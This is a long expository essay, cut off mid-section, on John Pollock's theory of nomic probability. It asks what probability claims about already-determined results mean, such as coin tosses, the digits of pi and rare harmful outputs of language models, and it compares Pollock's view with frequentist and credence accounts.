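# Nomic probability and what probability claims about deterministic computations mean

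## Probability claims about results that are already fixed

Nomic probability is the name that the philosopher John Pollock gave to what he took to be the basic kind of objective probability: a proportion among physically possible objects. ("Nomic" comes from the Greek word for law, since the laws of physics settle what counts as possible here.) His theory is one answer to an old question, which is what a probability statement is about. The question becomes harder when the statement concerns a computation, because the result of a computation is usually settled before anyone learns it. Consider three claims:

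- A coin that someone tossed once and then destroyed had probability 1/2 of landing heads.
- The trillionth decimal digit of pi is even with probability 1/2.
- This neural network will give a harmful answer with probability one in a million.

The claim about the coin sounds ordinary because most people take the number to describe how a coin of that build behaves, even though this coin landed one way and nobody will toss it again. The claims about pi and the network are stranger. The trillionth digit of pi follows from the definition of pi. No process selects it, and it is even or odd in the same way that 17 is odd. The network works by fixed arithmetic, so the question a user types already determines whether the answer will be harmful. Nothing in either case is left to chance, so the only possible probabilities seem to be 0 and 1.

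People still give such results probabilities between 0 and 1, and act on them. The clearest practical case is language models, the neural networks that answer written questions by producing text. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful output, and so produces one harmful output a day on average. Their footnote equates this average with the chance of at least one harmful output on a given day, which is not quite right. If the queries are independent, that chance is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 63%, and it passes 99% over five days. In this sense, heavy use turns low-probability events into what *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which deals with probabilities as small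 as $10^{-9}$, calls "eventual certainties". As Dorman and Gillman note in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), developers may well never see such outputs in testing and still meet them after release. Whether the right number is $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-9}$ can therefore matter a great deal, so it would be good to know what the number measures.

Some engineers deny that a probability assigned to a deterministic program's result measures anything. In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Tudor (2015) rejected a correspondent's description of software execution as a random process. Both men accepted that a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when exactly those circumstances recur. Tudor concluded that a program "either works [in the context of use] or it doesn't". In 2022 he and Daniels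 called it "flawed" to model software execution as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same probability of success each time. Ladkin (2022) replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that their examples did not meet the conditions for a Bernoulli process.

### Frequency, credence and chance

The mathematics of probability does not settle the dispute. Its usual axioms, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, are that no probability is below 0, that the whole set of possibilities has probability 1, and that if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Each face of a fair die has probability 1/6, so an even number has probability 3/6. The *conditional probability* of A given B is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B, provided that B's probability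 is above 0. For example, the probability that the die shows a 1, given that it shows an odd number, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

Many things that have nothing to do with probability obey these rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists length, area and mass, rescaled so that the total is 1. It also mentions a function that assigns 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one. Someone who will only grant that a program works or doesn't is in effect using that function. According to the entry, though, a concept of probability has to allow values between 0 and 1, at least in principle. The literature has three standard candidates for where such a value could come from in the cases of the coin, the digit and the network.

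A *relative frequency* is the share of actual cases of one kind that are also of another kind. If a coin lands heads in nine of its ten tosses, its relative frequency of heads is 0.9, even if the coin is perfectly fair. Relative frequencies are easy to check by counting. But a coin that is tossed only once has a relative frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its shape and balance, so the coin claim cannot be a statement of that coin's relative frequency.

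A *credence* is a reasoner's degree of belief in a proposition, traditionally measured by betting. Someone who thinks 30 cents is a fair price to buy or sell a bet that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow has a credence of 0.3 in rain. A credence always belongs to a particular reasoner, so two people with different information can have different credences in the same proposition without either being mistaken.

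A *chance* is an objective probability of a single event, meaning that it does not depend on what anyone believes. The usual example is a radium atom, which has a chance of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. Chances may change with time. Once the atom has decayed, the chance that it decays in that year is 1.

### Indefinite and definite probabilities

There is a further distinction that cuts across these candidates, and much of Pollock's theory depends on it. Pollock, in *Probable Probabilities*, illustrates it with lactose intolerance. One can ask how probable it is that an adult male of Slavic descent is lactose intolerant. The answer relates two properties, being an adult male of Slavic descent and being lactose intolerant, and it is about no man in particular. This is an *indefinite probability*. Now suppose that Herman is an adult male of Slavic descent and his doctor has to decide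 how to treat him. The doctor wants the probability that Herman is lactose intolerant. That is a *definite probability*, which attaches to one proposition about a particular case. (Pollock's later terms are "generic" for indefinite and "singular" for definite.)

Surveys and experiments mostly give us indefinite probabilities, but we mostly need definite ones to make decisions. Philosophers call the inference from indefinite to definite probabilities direct inference. It is difficult because Herman has many properties besides his sex, age and descent, and the indefinite probability of lactose intolerance may be different for each combination of them.

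Pollock uses the destroyed coin to show that an indefinite probability need not be a relative frequency. We can call the coin fair, meaning that the probability of heads on a toss of it was 0.5, even though the only frequency available is 0 or 1. He concludes that an account of such probabilities must cover possible tosses as well as actual ones. The coin claim fits this account well. The pi claim fits less easily, because it is worded as a definite probability about one digit. The indefinite probability that a decimal digit of pi is even is related, but it is a different claim, and its truth would not by itself justify assigning any probability to the trillionth digit being even. The network claim could be about either kind of probability, because it mentions one network but does not specify which question the network will answer.

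### Determined and predictable

A computation is *deterministic* if its starting state and inputs fix everything that follows. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, explain this for single instructions. If an instruction adds 1 to a stored number x, and x was 7 beforehand, then x is 8 afterwards and nothing else in the computer's memory has changed. They call this last condition crucial. When every instruction in a program works like this, the starting memory and the sequence of inputs determine the program's path. Ladkin and colleagues call such a program "nominally deterministic". They include "nominally" because, on real machines, a faulty component, a clock reading, or two processes that alter the same memory in a varying order can make two runs with the same inputs differ.

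This definition does not depend on what anyone knows, but whether a result is *predictable* depends on somebody's information, time and computing power. A result can therefore be completely determined even though nobody can predict it. Programmers design pseudo-random number generators to produce such results. Given the same prompt, a generator returns the same number every time, but in practice nobody can work out the number without running the generator. Ladkin and colleagues also describe a short program that starts from 0.534, applies one quadratic formula repeatedly for a very large number of steps, and outputs 1 if the final value is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The formula involves no randomness, but no one can practically say in advance which output will appear. They mention a well-known formula of the same type, the logistic map, which replaces x by $\lambda x(1-x)$. With $\lambda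 = 4$, prediction is difficult because a small gap between two starting values roughly doubles with each step on average, so a gap of one millionth grows to the width of the whole range in about twenty steps.

The digits of pi are another example, though they take longer to compute. In March 2022 a program finished computing pi to 100 trillion decimal places after 157 days, and the last digit was 0, as Iwao (2022), who ran the calculation, reports in *A bigger piece of the pi*. That digit was already 0 the day before the program finished, when nobody could have known it. The technology publisher StorageReview extended the record to 314 trillion digits in November 2025, according to Live Science's *Pi has been calculated to trillions of digits*. The trillionth digit has long been known. In 2002, Science News reported a computation by Yasumasa Kanada that ran past 1.24 trillion places. Anyone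 who assigns probability 1/2 to the trillionth digit being even is leaving out information that others can look up. The record page *5 Trillion Digits of Pi* lists a 9 in the four-trillionth place and a 2 in the five-trillionth, so the first of these digits is odd and the second is even.

The coin may be more like the digit than it first seems. Ladkin and colleagues imagine a robot hand that throws a die in a closed room. The die's position, speed and spin at release, along with the air currents, determine which face lands up. A spectator who films the release and sends the data to a fast enough computer could know the face in advance, while one behind a screen can only bet. Coins obey the same mechanics, so if the coin claim is true, it may well be true of an outcome that was already settled when the coin left the hand.

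Tudor's premise still holds, but it concerns one fully specified set of circumstances at a time. Ladkin and colleagues describe two ways for a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to arise without contradicting it. They compare the first to guessing how many orange sweets there are in a jar. The number is already fixed, and the probability comes from the players, who cannot count the sweets but can each sensibly ask how probable it is that a guess falls within five of the correct number. The second starts from a program's inputs, some of which make it fail. If the inputs arrive with certain frequencies, one can ask what proportion of runs will fail.

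These two numbers can differ for the same program. Suppose a program fails on exactly one of a million equally common inputs. An engineer who has found the bad input, and sees it coming next, should be almost certain of a failure, even though the proportion of failures over all inputs is still one in a million.

### Networks and their weights

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called *weights*, adds up the results, and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing it with 0 if it is negative. A large network has billions of weights. Training adjusts them little by little until the outputs on a stock of examples are good enough. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network computes a single function, which gives each input exactly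 one output, just as each number has exactly one square. In a language model the input is a piece of text, cut into short units called tokens, and the output is a score for every token that might come next.

If a program running a language model always picks the highest-scoring token, the question determines the whole answer. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study small models in this setting. They treat the model as a deterministic function and estimate the probability that it outputs a particular token, choosing tokens for which that probability is between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. These probabilities are consistent with determinism because Wu and Hilton first specify a probability distribution over the inputs.

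Companies often have the program draw each token at random instead, with higher-scoring tokens more likely, so the same question can get different answers. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with safety training. When the program always took the top-scoring token, the model answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request at random, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. With random draws, a probability of harm can describe the draws for a single question, without a distribution over questions. But the puzzle remains, because the "random" draws usually come from a pseudo-random generator. Fixing the generator's starting number, its seed, fixes the answer again, since the seed is then one more input to a deterministic computation.

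So "one in a million" is an incomplete description of a network until someone specifies what the number is a proportion of, or whose degree of belief it is. It might be the proportion of users' questions that get harmful answers, or the proportion of possible seeds that produce a harmful answer to one question. It might be a proportion of the networks that the same design could have produced with other weights, in which case it may not be true of this network. Or it might be the degree of belief of an engineer who knows the weights but has not run the program. All four numbers could be different for the same network, and an observation that refutes one may not refute the others. The same question applies to the digit of pi, where it is much less clear that there is any population to take a proportion of.

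## Pollock's definition of nomic probability

Pollock handles the coin that someone tossed once and then destroyed by taking a proportion over the tosses that could have happened as well as the one that did. Most of his definition specifies which possible cases count. *Probabilities for AI* (Pollock, 2009) approaches the definition through laws of nature. The law that all electrons are negatively charged implies that any electron that could have existed would also be negatively charged. Pollock thinks that statistical laws work in the same way, with a proportion in place of "all". His example is a law that gives a hadron (a particle built from quarks, such as a proton) a 0.5 probability of being negatively charged. He takes this to mean that half of all physically possible hadrons would be negatively charged.

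### Pairs of worlds and objects

A *possible world* is a complete way that things could have been. Pollock's *Nomic Probability and the Foundations of Induction* (1990) describes worlds as maximally specific, meaning that every question of fact has an answer in each world. A *physically possible world* is one compatible with all the physical laws. Such worlds can differ in what exists and how they began. One may lack the Earth, and another may contain a coin that nobody in our world minted. If relativity is correct, no physically possible world contains an object with mass that travels faster than light in a vacuum.

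Pollock defines the nomic probability prob(F/G) as the proportion of physically possible Gs that are F. A *physically possible G* is an ordered pair ⟨w, x⟩, where w is a physically possible world and x is an object that has the property G in w. The pair counts as F if x is also F in w. Pollock uses pairs instead of objects because the same object can be G in one world and not in another, so he counts an object once for each physically possible world in which it is G.

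Suppose there were only two physically possible worlds and two objects, a and b.

| World | Object | Is it G there? | Is it F there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | yes | yes |
| 1 | b | yes | no |
| 2 | a | yes | yes |
| 2 | b | no | does not matter |

The three physically possible G's are ⟨1, a⟩, ⟨1, b⟩ and ⟨2, a⟩. Two of them are F, so prob(F/G) is 2/3. The relative frequency of F among the G's is 1/2 in world 1 and 1 in world 2. The nomic probability differs from both. It also differs from their average, 3/4, because each pair counts once, so a world with more G's contributes more.

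A small change to the table shows why we need to count pairs of worlds and objects rather than objects alone. Suppose a is not F in world 2. Then a is F in one world and not in the other, so there is no single answer to whether a belongs among the possible objects that are F. Counting pairs avoids this problem, because ⟨1, a⟩ is F and ⟨2, a⟩ is not. The proportion is then 1/3.

In the 1990 book, Pollock treats a property itself as a set of such pairs. Being red, for instance, is the set of all pairs ⟨w, x⟩ such that x is red in w. A relation between two objects is a set of triples ⟨w, x, y⟩.

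The toy case is unrealistic mainly because it is finite. Pollock assumes that if the laws of nature allow anything to have a property, infinitely many physically possible things have it, because something has it in infinitely many worlds. The destroyed coin's only actual toss is one pair in an infinite set.

### When two properties count as one

Pollock also assumes that properties are "rather coarsely individuated", meaning that F and G are the same property if they belong to exactly the same pairs and so coincide in every physically possible world.

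Two properties can be different even if they apply to exactly the same things in the actual world. In a stock example from philosophy, every animal with a heart also has kidneys. Even if that is true, having a heart and having kidneys are different properties, because the laws of physics allow an animal with a heart and no kidneys. But if relativity is correct, "has mass" and "has mass and moves slower than light in a vacuum" are the same property, because no physically possible world contains an object with the first but not the second. All physically impossible properties are also the same property, since the set of pairs is empty for each.

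So replacing the description of G with a physically equivalent one cannot change prob(F/G). This is reasonable if the probability is a proportion among possible things, but it would be a flaw in a measure of belief, because a student can know that an object has mass and still wonder whether it moves slower than light. Mathematically equivalent properties also coincide in every world, so the assumption treats many properties of computations as the same too.

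In the one-way version of this relation, F is a *subproperty* of G if every physically possible F is also a G. For example, "is a hadron with negative charge" is a subproperty of "is a hadron".

### The rules for proportions

Pollock writes the definition as

$$\text{prob}(F/G)=\rho(\mathbf{F},\mathbf{G}),$$

where the bold letters stand for the sets of physically possible F's and G's, and the *proportion function* $\rho(X,Y)$ gives the share of Y that lies in X. If Y is finite, this share is a matter of counting:

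$$\rho(X,Y)=\frac{\#(X\cap Y)}{\#Y}.$$

Here $\#$ stands for the number of members in a set, and $X\cap Y$ is the set of things in both X and Y. This rule gives 2/3 in the toy case.

For infinite sets Pollock offers no such formula. He assumes that proportions there obey the standard rules for conditional probabilities:

- $0\le\rho(X,Y)\le 1$.
- If every member of Y is in X, then $\rho(X,Y)=1$.
- If Z is not empty, and no member of Z is in both X and Y, then $\rho(X\cup Y,Z)=\rho(X,Z)+\rho(Y,Z)$.
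- If Z is not empty, then $\rho(X\cap Y,Z)=\rho(X,Z)\cdot\rho(Y,X\cap Z)$.

Under the fourth rule, if half the pupils in a school sing in the choir and a third of the choir play the piano, then a sixth of the pupils do both. The last two rules exclude an empty Z because the second rule makes every proportion in an empty set equal to 1, so adding two of them would give 2.

Pollock (2011), in *Reasoning defeasibly about probabilities*, explains that these rules are not enough for his purposes because the standard calculus deals with definite probabilities. He adds four rules about variables because a calculus for indefinite probabilities needs them, much as a logic with "all" and "some" needs rules that a logic of whole sentences lacks.

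*Universality* is the rule that if A is contained in B, then $\rho(B,A)=1$. This is the second rule above with different letters, and the 2011 paper leaves it out.

The *finite set principle* connects proportions among sets with proportions among lists. The two-member subsets of {1, 2, 3} have sums of 3, 4 and 5, so two of the three subsets have an odd sum. Of the six ordered lists of two different members, four have an odd sum. The proportion is 2/3 either way because each subset corresponds to two lists. Pollock assumes that this agreement also holds when the original set is infinite, for subsets of any fixed finite size.

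Suppose that for each y that is G, the proportion of F's among the x's related to y lies between p and q. By the *projection principle*, among all pairs of such a y and an x related to it, the proportion in which x is F also lies between p and q. Pollock illustrates this with the whole numbers from 0 up to y, where y is 5, 6 or 7. The proportion of even numbers is 3/6 in the first group, 4/7 in the second and 4/8 in the third. The three groups give 21 pairs, and x is even in 11 of them. The combined proportion, 11/21, lies between 1/2 and 4/7 because it is an average of the three proportions, weighted by the sizes of the groups.

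The principle counts pairs, but Pollock's gloss on it in the 2009 paper counts each x only once, which can give a different result when the groups overlap. If one group is {a, b}, the other is {b, c}, and only b is F, then half of each group is F. Half of the four pairs are also F, but only one of the three objects is.

The *crossproduct principle* is about combinations of members from two sets. If C and D are not empty, then

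$$\rho(A\times B,\,C\times D)=\rho(A,C)\cdot\rho(B,D),$$

where $C\times D$ is the set of all pairs with a first member from C and a second from D. With a pack of 52 cards and the six faces of a die there are 312 such pairs. 39 of them combine a heart with an even face, which is 1/8, or 1/4 times 1/2.

### How conservative the assumptions are

Pollock calls this a "fairly conservative set of assumptions" because all four added principles are theorems of elementary set theory when the sets are finite, so he assumes only that the same algebra holds for infinite sets. This assumption is stronger than it looks in two places.

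The first is the crossproduct principle. Pollock says people often object that it relies on a hidden assumption of statistical independence. He replies that this confuses proportions with probabilities, because proportions in finite sets come from counting members and the notion of independence makes no sense there. The product rule for cards and dice is therefore just arithmetic, since $C\times D$ contains every combination exactly once.

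The reply works for finite sets, but in infinite sets the crossproduct principle rules out proportions that the earlier rules allow. For pairs of whole numbers, the counting rule for finite sets and the four conditional rules allow a proportion function that gives all the weight to matching pairs such as (3, 3) and (4, 4). Such a function can give the even numbers a proportion of 1/2 among the whole numbers, and also give pairs of two even numbers a proportion of 1/2 among all pairs. The crossproduct principle requires the second proportion to be 1/4. That may well be the right requirement, but in infinite sets it does not follow from counting, and the principle has the same role as an assumption of independence in ordinary probability theory.

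The projection principle has a subtler problem. As Pollock states it, F concerns x alone. If F may also concern y, the principle is still true of all finite sets, but it leads to a contradiction in infinite ones. A single whole number must have proportion 0 among all the whole numbers, because for every n it makes up 1/n of some set of n numbers, so by the fourth conditional rule its proportion in the whole cannot exceed 1/n. By addition, any finite set of numbers also has proportion 0. Consider all pairs of whole numbers (x, y). For any given y, only finitely many x's are less than or equal to y, so their proportion is 0, and the extended principle gives proportion 0 to the pairs in which x is at most y. The same reasoning with x fixed gives proportion 0 to the pairs in which y is at most x. But every pair belongs to at least one of these groups, so the two proportions should add up to at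 least 1.

Pollock's wording avoids the contradiction. However, one proof in the May 2007 version of *Probable Probabilities* applies the principle to a formula that mentions both variables, so Pollock does not seem to keep to the restriction. The theorem he proves there may still be true, but this shows that a rule can hold in every finite case and still be unsafe for infinite sets.

Pollock had met this kind of difficulty before, in his 1990 book, with a further group of axioms for proportions that he calls "exotic". He describes them as intuitive but riskier, and reports that many intuitive candidates for such axioms are inconsistent when taken together. He concludes that intuitions about them should not be trusted without qualification.

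### What fixes a proportion in an infinite set

The definition still doesn't provide a way to find $\rho$ for the infinite sets it concerns. Pollock thinks it unlikely that anyone could pick out the right proportion function without appealing to prob itself. So he postulates only that some proportion function is related to prob by the equation, and he takes this to describe the formal properties of prob.

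Could counting do better? The even numbers show why it cannot. In the usual order 1, 2, 3, 4, …, the share of even numbers among the first n numbers approaches 1/2 as n grows. Now list the whole numbers with two odd ones before each even one:

1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …

Every whole number still appears exactly once, but the share of even numbers among the first n entries now approaches 1/3. Longer runs of odd numbers would bring this limit as close to 0 as one likes, and longer runs of even numbers would bring it as close to 1. One could treat the usual order of the whole numbers as the right one, but physically possible coin tosses have no usual order. Infinitely many of them land heads and infinitely many land tails, which does not by itself make the proportion of heads 1/2.

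The axioms do not settle the matter either, since they only concern which things belong to which sets. Suppose that some proportion function satisfies all of them, and gives the even numbers 1/2 and the multiples of three 1/3. We can pair the even numbers with the multiples of three, and the odd numbers with the numbers that are not multiples of three. We can then define a second function that gives each set whatever the first gives its counterpart. The second function gives the even numbers 1/3, and it satisfies the same axioms because relabelling the numbers does not affect which sets contain which.

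Proportions in infinite sets also violate *countable additivity*, a rule in most textbooks that extends the addition rule from two exclusive cases to an endless list of them. Each whole number has proportion 0 among the whole numbers, so the rule would give the set of all whole numbers proportion 0, but its proportion must be 1. Pollock does without countable additivity and points out that Bruno de Finetti, Leonard Savage and other writers on the foundations of probability had questioned or rejected it.

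So the equation does not define prob in terms of something one could work out independently. In the 1990 book, Pollock proposes to analyse nomic probability by its conceptual role, the part it plays in reasoning. The analysis has four parts: a way to learn nomic probabilities from observations, a calculus for deriving some of them from others, rules for when they justify a belief, and an account of direct inference. The talk of proportions belongs to the calculus. At the end of the book, he adds that the ontology of possible objects and possible worlds "need not be taken seriously".

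That makes the theory easier to accept, but if the possible tosses need not be taken seriously, it is harder to see what makes 0.5 the correct number for the destroyed coin and 0.4 an incorrect one. Pollock seems more committed in the 2011 paper, where he describes his approach as a "realistic possible worlds semantics" that takes worlds and the objects in them as basic, though he says that his results mostly don't depend on how one understands them. In both places he explains how anyone could know the number by saying that the book shows $\rho$ and prob to be interdefinable, so the evidence for a value of prob also determines $\rho$. This explains how to find out the proportion, but not what makes the proportion what it is.

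### Learning a nomic probability from a sample

The evidence comes from *statistical induction*. Someone observes a sample of G's, finds the relative frequency of F's in it, and infers that prob(F/G) is approximately that frequency. If a coin lands heads 503 times in 1,000 tosses, the estimated probability of heads for coins of that build is about 0.5. Pollock had once held that principles of induction cannot be justified by anything more fundamental. In the 1990 book he rejects this view and derives statistical induction from his calculus together with his rules for when a probability justifies a belief.

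A theorem from the later papers gives some idea of why samples might be informative about an infinite set. Suppose the proportion of A's in an infinite set B is p. Then for any margin of error, nearly all large enough finite subsets of B have a share of A's within that margin of p. Pollock calls this the law of large numbers for proportions. The proof starts with lists of three different members of B. By the crossproduct principle, the proportion of these lists in which the first two members are A's and the third is not is $p\cdot p\cdot(1-p)$. Adding the proportions for each possible order gives the proportion of lists with exactly two A's, and the finite set principle extends the result from lists to subsets. The same steps give the binomial formula for longer lists. For p = 1/2, more than 99.8% of subsets with 1,000 members have a share of A's between 0.45 and 0.55.

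Actual samples are a special kind of subset, however, because all of their members come from one world. In the toy case, a sample that contained every G in world 2 would give an estimate of 1, when the correct probability is 2/3. The theorem is about subsets in general and does not show whether samples from a single world are as representative.

### The statistical syllogism

The *statistical syllogism* is a rule for drawing a conclusion about a particular case from a value of prob(F/G). According to Pollock, if c is G and prob(F/G) is at least r, where r is above 0.5, then this is a defeasible reason to believe that c is F, and the reason is stronger the higher r is. A reason is *defeasible* if further information can defeat it without making any of the premises false. The rule also requires F to be "projectible" with respect to G. Pollock takes this restriction from the theory of induction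 and admits that nobody has a good analysis of it.

People reason like this all the time. *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of someone about to drop a bunch of keys. Things usually fall to the ground when released, so the person confidently expects the keys to fall, though the generalization does not guarantee it. Pollock's other example is a reader who believes a newspaper report that the President is visiting Guatemala. The reader believes that certain kinds of reports in certain kinds of newspapers tend to be true and that this report is one of them, though nobody thinks everything in newspapers is true.

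The syllogism concludes that the President is visiting Guatemala, with no probability attached, whereas direct inference concludes with a definite probability. The syllogism therefore gives no reason to believe that a single toss of a fair coin will land heads, or that it will land tails, because each has a probability of 0.5 and the syllogism requires a probability above 0.5.

More specific information can defeat the inference. Under Pollock's principle of *subproperty defeat*, the original reason for believing that c is F no longer holds if c also has a further property H and prob(F/G&H) is lower than prob(F/G). (Again, H has to be projectible with respect to G.) The principle is so named because "G and H" is a subproperty of G. Such information is an *undercutting* defeater, which removes the support for the conclusion without giving a reason to think it false. A *rebutting* defeater does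 give such a reason, as a live broadcast of the President in Washington would.

Suppose that 95% of the front-page reports in a certain newspaper are true. A reader learns that the Guatemala report rests on one anonymous source, and that only 70% of front-page reports of that sort are true. This defeats the inference from the 95% figure, though nothing suggests that the report is false. As Pollock notes, the reader may still be able to make a weaker inference to the same conclusion from the 70% figure. If the figure for anonymous sources were 40%, the syllogism would no longer support the belief at all. Information that raised the probability, such as a second reporter having seen the plane land, would not defeat the original inference.

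The two proportions, 95% and 70%, are both correct. When the reader learns about the source, the proportions stay the same and only the belief they justify changes.

### From the early papers to the last ones

The theory developed over about 25 years. Pollock (1983) complained that probability theorists had been so taken with a pretty picture of how things ought to be that they ended up in epistemological absurdity. He proposed to start from how people justify their beliefs and only then ask how probability comes in. He later said that the statistical syllogism first took its present form in either this publication or another of his from 1983, though he traced its history back at least to the philosopher C. S. Peirce in the 1880s.

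In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Pollock says he had been developing nomic probability in "a number of recent papers". The paradox concerns an author who has good reason to believe each claim in a long book, but also that a book that long contains at least one mistake. A theory that lets people move from high probabilities to plain beliefs has to explain what such an author may believe, and Pollock argued that his rule for making that move could do so. He then summarized the theory in *Sketch of the Theory of Nomic Probability* (1987), published the full version in his 1990 book, and summarized it again in *The theory of nomic probability* (1992).

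The syllogism is slightly different in the book, where a high value of prob(F/G) is by itself a reason to believe that if c is G, then c is F. In the later version, "c is G" is one of the premises and the conclusion is that c is F. Pollock also had a larger set of basic principles in 1990. One of them, which he labeled PPROB, was that the probability of a G being F, given that prob(F/G) is r, is r. In the later papers, Pollock still calls such principles reasonable-seeming, but he does not assume them. He also replaces the book's stronger "Projection" principle with the more conservative one described above, and argues that subproperty defeat is the only basic kind of defeat the syllogism needs.

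The aim of those papers was to estimate probabilities that nobody has measured. The standard probability calculus leaves many of these undetermined. If two propositions have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the probability that both are true could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. Pollock proposes asking what value most of the possible cases would have. In his simplest example, someone is going to choose a subset of a set of ten million objects. 99% of all the subsets have a size within 0.08% of five million, so the chosen one will almost certainly have about five million members. He uses a version of this result for infinite sets to derive the rule that, without other information, it is defeasibly reasonable to assume that prob(F/G) is 0.5. He considers the rule "only occasionally useful", because people usually ask about prob(F/G) when they already have reason to think that F and G are connected.

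Pollock changed his terms late in his career. The May 2007 version of *Probable Probabilities* still uses "definite" and "indefinite" for the two kinds of probability, and *Probabilities for AI*, from February 2009, uses "singular" and "generic". In a footnote to the later paper, Pollock explains that he took "indefinite" from Jackson and Pargetter, who used it in 1973, and had never liked it. *Reasoning defeasibly about probabilities*, which keeps the new terms, appeared in January 2011, after his death.

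## Nomic probability compared with frequencies and credences

According to *finite frequentism*, the probability of A among the B's is the share of actual B's that are A, where the number of B's is finite. Pollock lists Bertrand Russell, R. B. Braithwaite, Henry Kyburg and Lawrence Sklar among those who held theories of this kind. His simplest argument against treating probabilities as relative frequencies is that a fair coin tossed once and then destroyed would have a probability of heads of either 0 or 1.

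A finite frequentist can resist this argument by denying that the coin had any probability of heads beyond its frequency, and by treating "fair" as a description of its shape. This view has an awkward consequence if someone tosses a balanced coin and a heavily loaded one, once each, and both land heads. It implies that both coins had a probability of heads of 1, so no difference in probability justified betting on them differently.

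The frequentist can instead count the tosses of all coins of the same build. This gives a sensible number if there are many such coins. However, the probability for the destroyed coin then depends on how other coins happen to land, perhaps centuries later, and it may have been the only coin of its build.

Hájek (1996), in *"Mises redux" — Redux*, collected fifteen arguments against finite frequentism. The best known is the problem of the single case, but more tosses don't remove the difficulty. Exactly half of 1,001 tosses cannot be heads, so on this view no coin could be fair after an odd number of tosses. One can also treat the 1,001 tosses as a single trial of a longer experiment. Whatever sequence came up then has a frequency of 1, although anyone would have called it extremely improbable beforehand.

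Finite counts also yield only fractions of whole numbers, whereas quantum physics allows irrational probabilities, as Pruss points out in *Defending infinitary frequentism from some arguments* (2012). A photon polarized at an angle θ to an ideal filter passes through it with probability $\cos^2\theta$. At 22.5 degrees this is $(2+\sqrt{2})/4$, or about 0.854, and no finite number of photons can have exactly this frequency. A frequency can come as close to this number as one likes, but if it only approximates the probability, the two are not identical. Steeger, who discussed Hájek's case in *Erkenntnis* in 2022, considers it a key argument that finite frequencies fail to recover the full richness of the probability calculus.

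Nomic probability avoids all these problems because it is a proportion over infinitely many possible tosses. Pollock notes that a proportion can be irrational only in an infinite set. Finite frequentism does have one advantage, which is that everyone can see what makes its numbers correct.

### Hypothetical frequencies

Several earlier writers had also responded to the limits of actual frequencies by counting possible cases. Kyburg named the results "hypothetical frequency theories". According to Pollock he was also the first to construct a precise one, though he did not endorse it. The theories differ in what they count:

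- C. S. Peirce, perhaps the first to suggest something of the kind, held that a die has a "would-be", similar to a person's habit, which only an endless series of throws would fully express.
- The statistician R. A. Fisher (1922) took probabilities to be ratios in a "hypothetical infinite population" from which the actual data are a random sample.
- Karl Popper attached probabilities to an experimental set-up, and called them *propensities*. A set-up has a propensity to produce certain frequencies when someone repeats the experiment, even if nobody ever does.
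- Bas van Fraassen counted outcomes in models of ideal experiments that go on without end.

Pollock thought that propensities made intuitive sense but that existing theories did little to clarify them. In his 1990 book he defined several kinds of propensity in terms of nomic probability.

In the standard version of hypothetical frequentism, the probability of heads is the limit the share of heads would approach if the tosses went on forever. Hájek later published another fifteen arguments, this time against hypothetical frequentism. Pruss, who defends a version of the view, thinks fourteen of them are strong against the standard version. Only some of the main objections affect nomic probability.

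An endless sequence of tosses is hard to imagine. A coin wears away if tossed often enough, and a world in which the tosses never stop would be very unlike ours. It isn't clear why events there should matter to a coin tossed once in our world. Pollock avoids this objection because his infinitely many possible tosses can be in different worlds, with only one toss in each.

A worse problem is that no particular sequence is the one that would have occurred. If the coin is fair and the tosses are independent, every sequence is possible, including one in which the coin always lands heads and the limit is 1. Sequences with the wrong limit provably have a total probability of 0, but the proof uses the probabilities that the limit was supposed to define. Ismael (2011), in *A Modest Proposal About Chance*, explains why this problem is hard to avoid. By Bernoulli's law, the relative frequency in a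 typical group of cases approaches the probability as the group grows, but the two can still differ in a group of any size. The connection between frequencies and probabilities therefore itself involves probability. Pollock does not have to choose a sequence, because he counts the tosses in all physically possible worlds, including those in which a fair coin always lands heads.

The limit also depends on the order of the tosses, just as the share of even numbers depends on how one lists the whole numbers. Tosses have an order in time and another in space, and the two can give different limits. This objection does not apply to Pollock's proportion function ρ, which compares sets, because sets have no order. But the hypothetical frequentist needed the order to calculate anything, so Pollock avoids the objection only by giving up the calculation.

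Hájek's fifteenth argument, the one that doesn't persuade Pruss, involves *infinitesimals*, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. Some philosophers want infinitesimal probabilities so that possible events don't have to have probability 0, as impossible ones do. Pollock doesn't use them and accepts that a probability of 1 may allow infinitely many exceptions. For example, the probability that a real number is irrational is plausibly 1, although infinitely many real numbers are rational.

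He can still reason about the exceptions because he takes conditional probabilities as basic. The probability that 2x is irrational is 1 given that x is a real number, and 0 given that x is rational. The usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio gives no answer in the second case because it would require dividing by 0.

The objection that frequentism creates too many probabilities may be even more serious for Pollock. If a shelf holds two teaspoons and two umbrellas, half of the objects on it are teaspoons, but nobody would take this for a law of nature. Pollock's definition assigns a proportion of teaspoons to the set of all physically possible things that are teaspoons or umbrellas. No law of physics seems to determine how many possible teaspoons there are for each possible umbrella. Yet Pollock's axioms give every pair of sets a proportion, and he lets us provisionally assume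 that prob(F/G) is 0.5 for any properties F and G, provided that the laws allow something to be G.

### What could make a proportion correct

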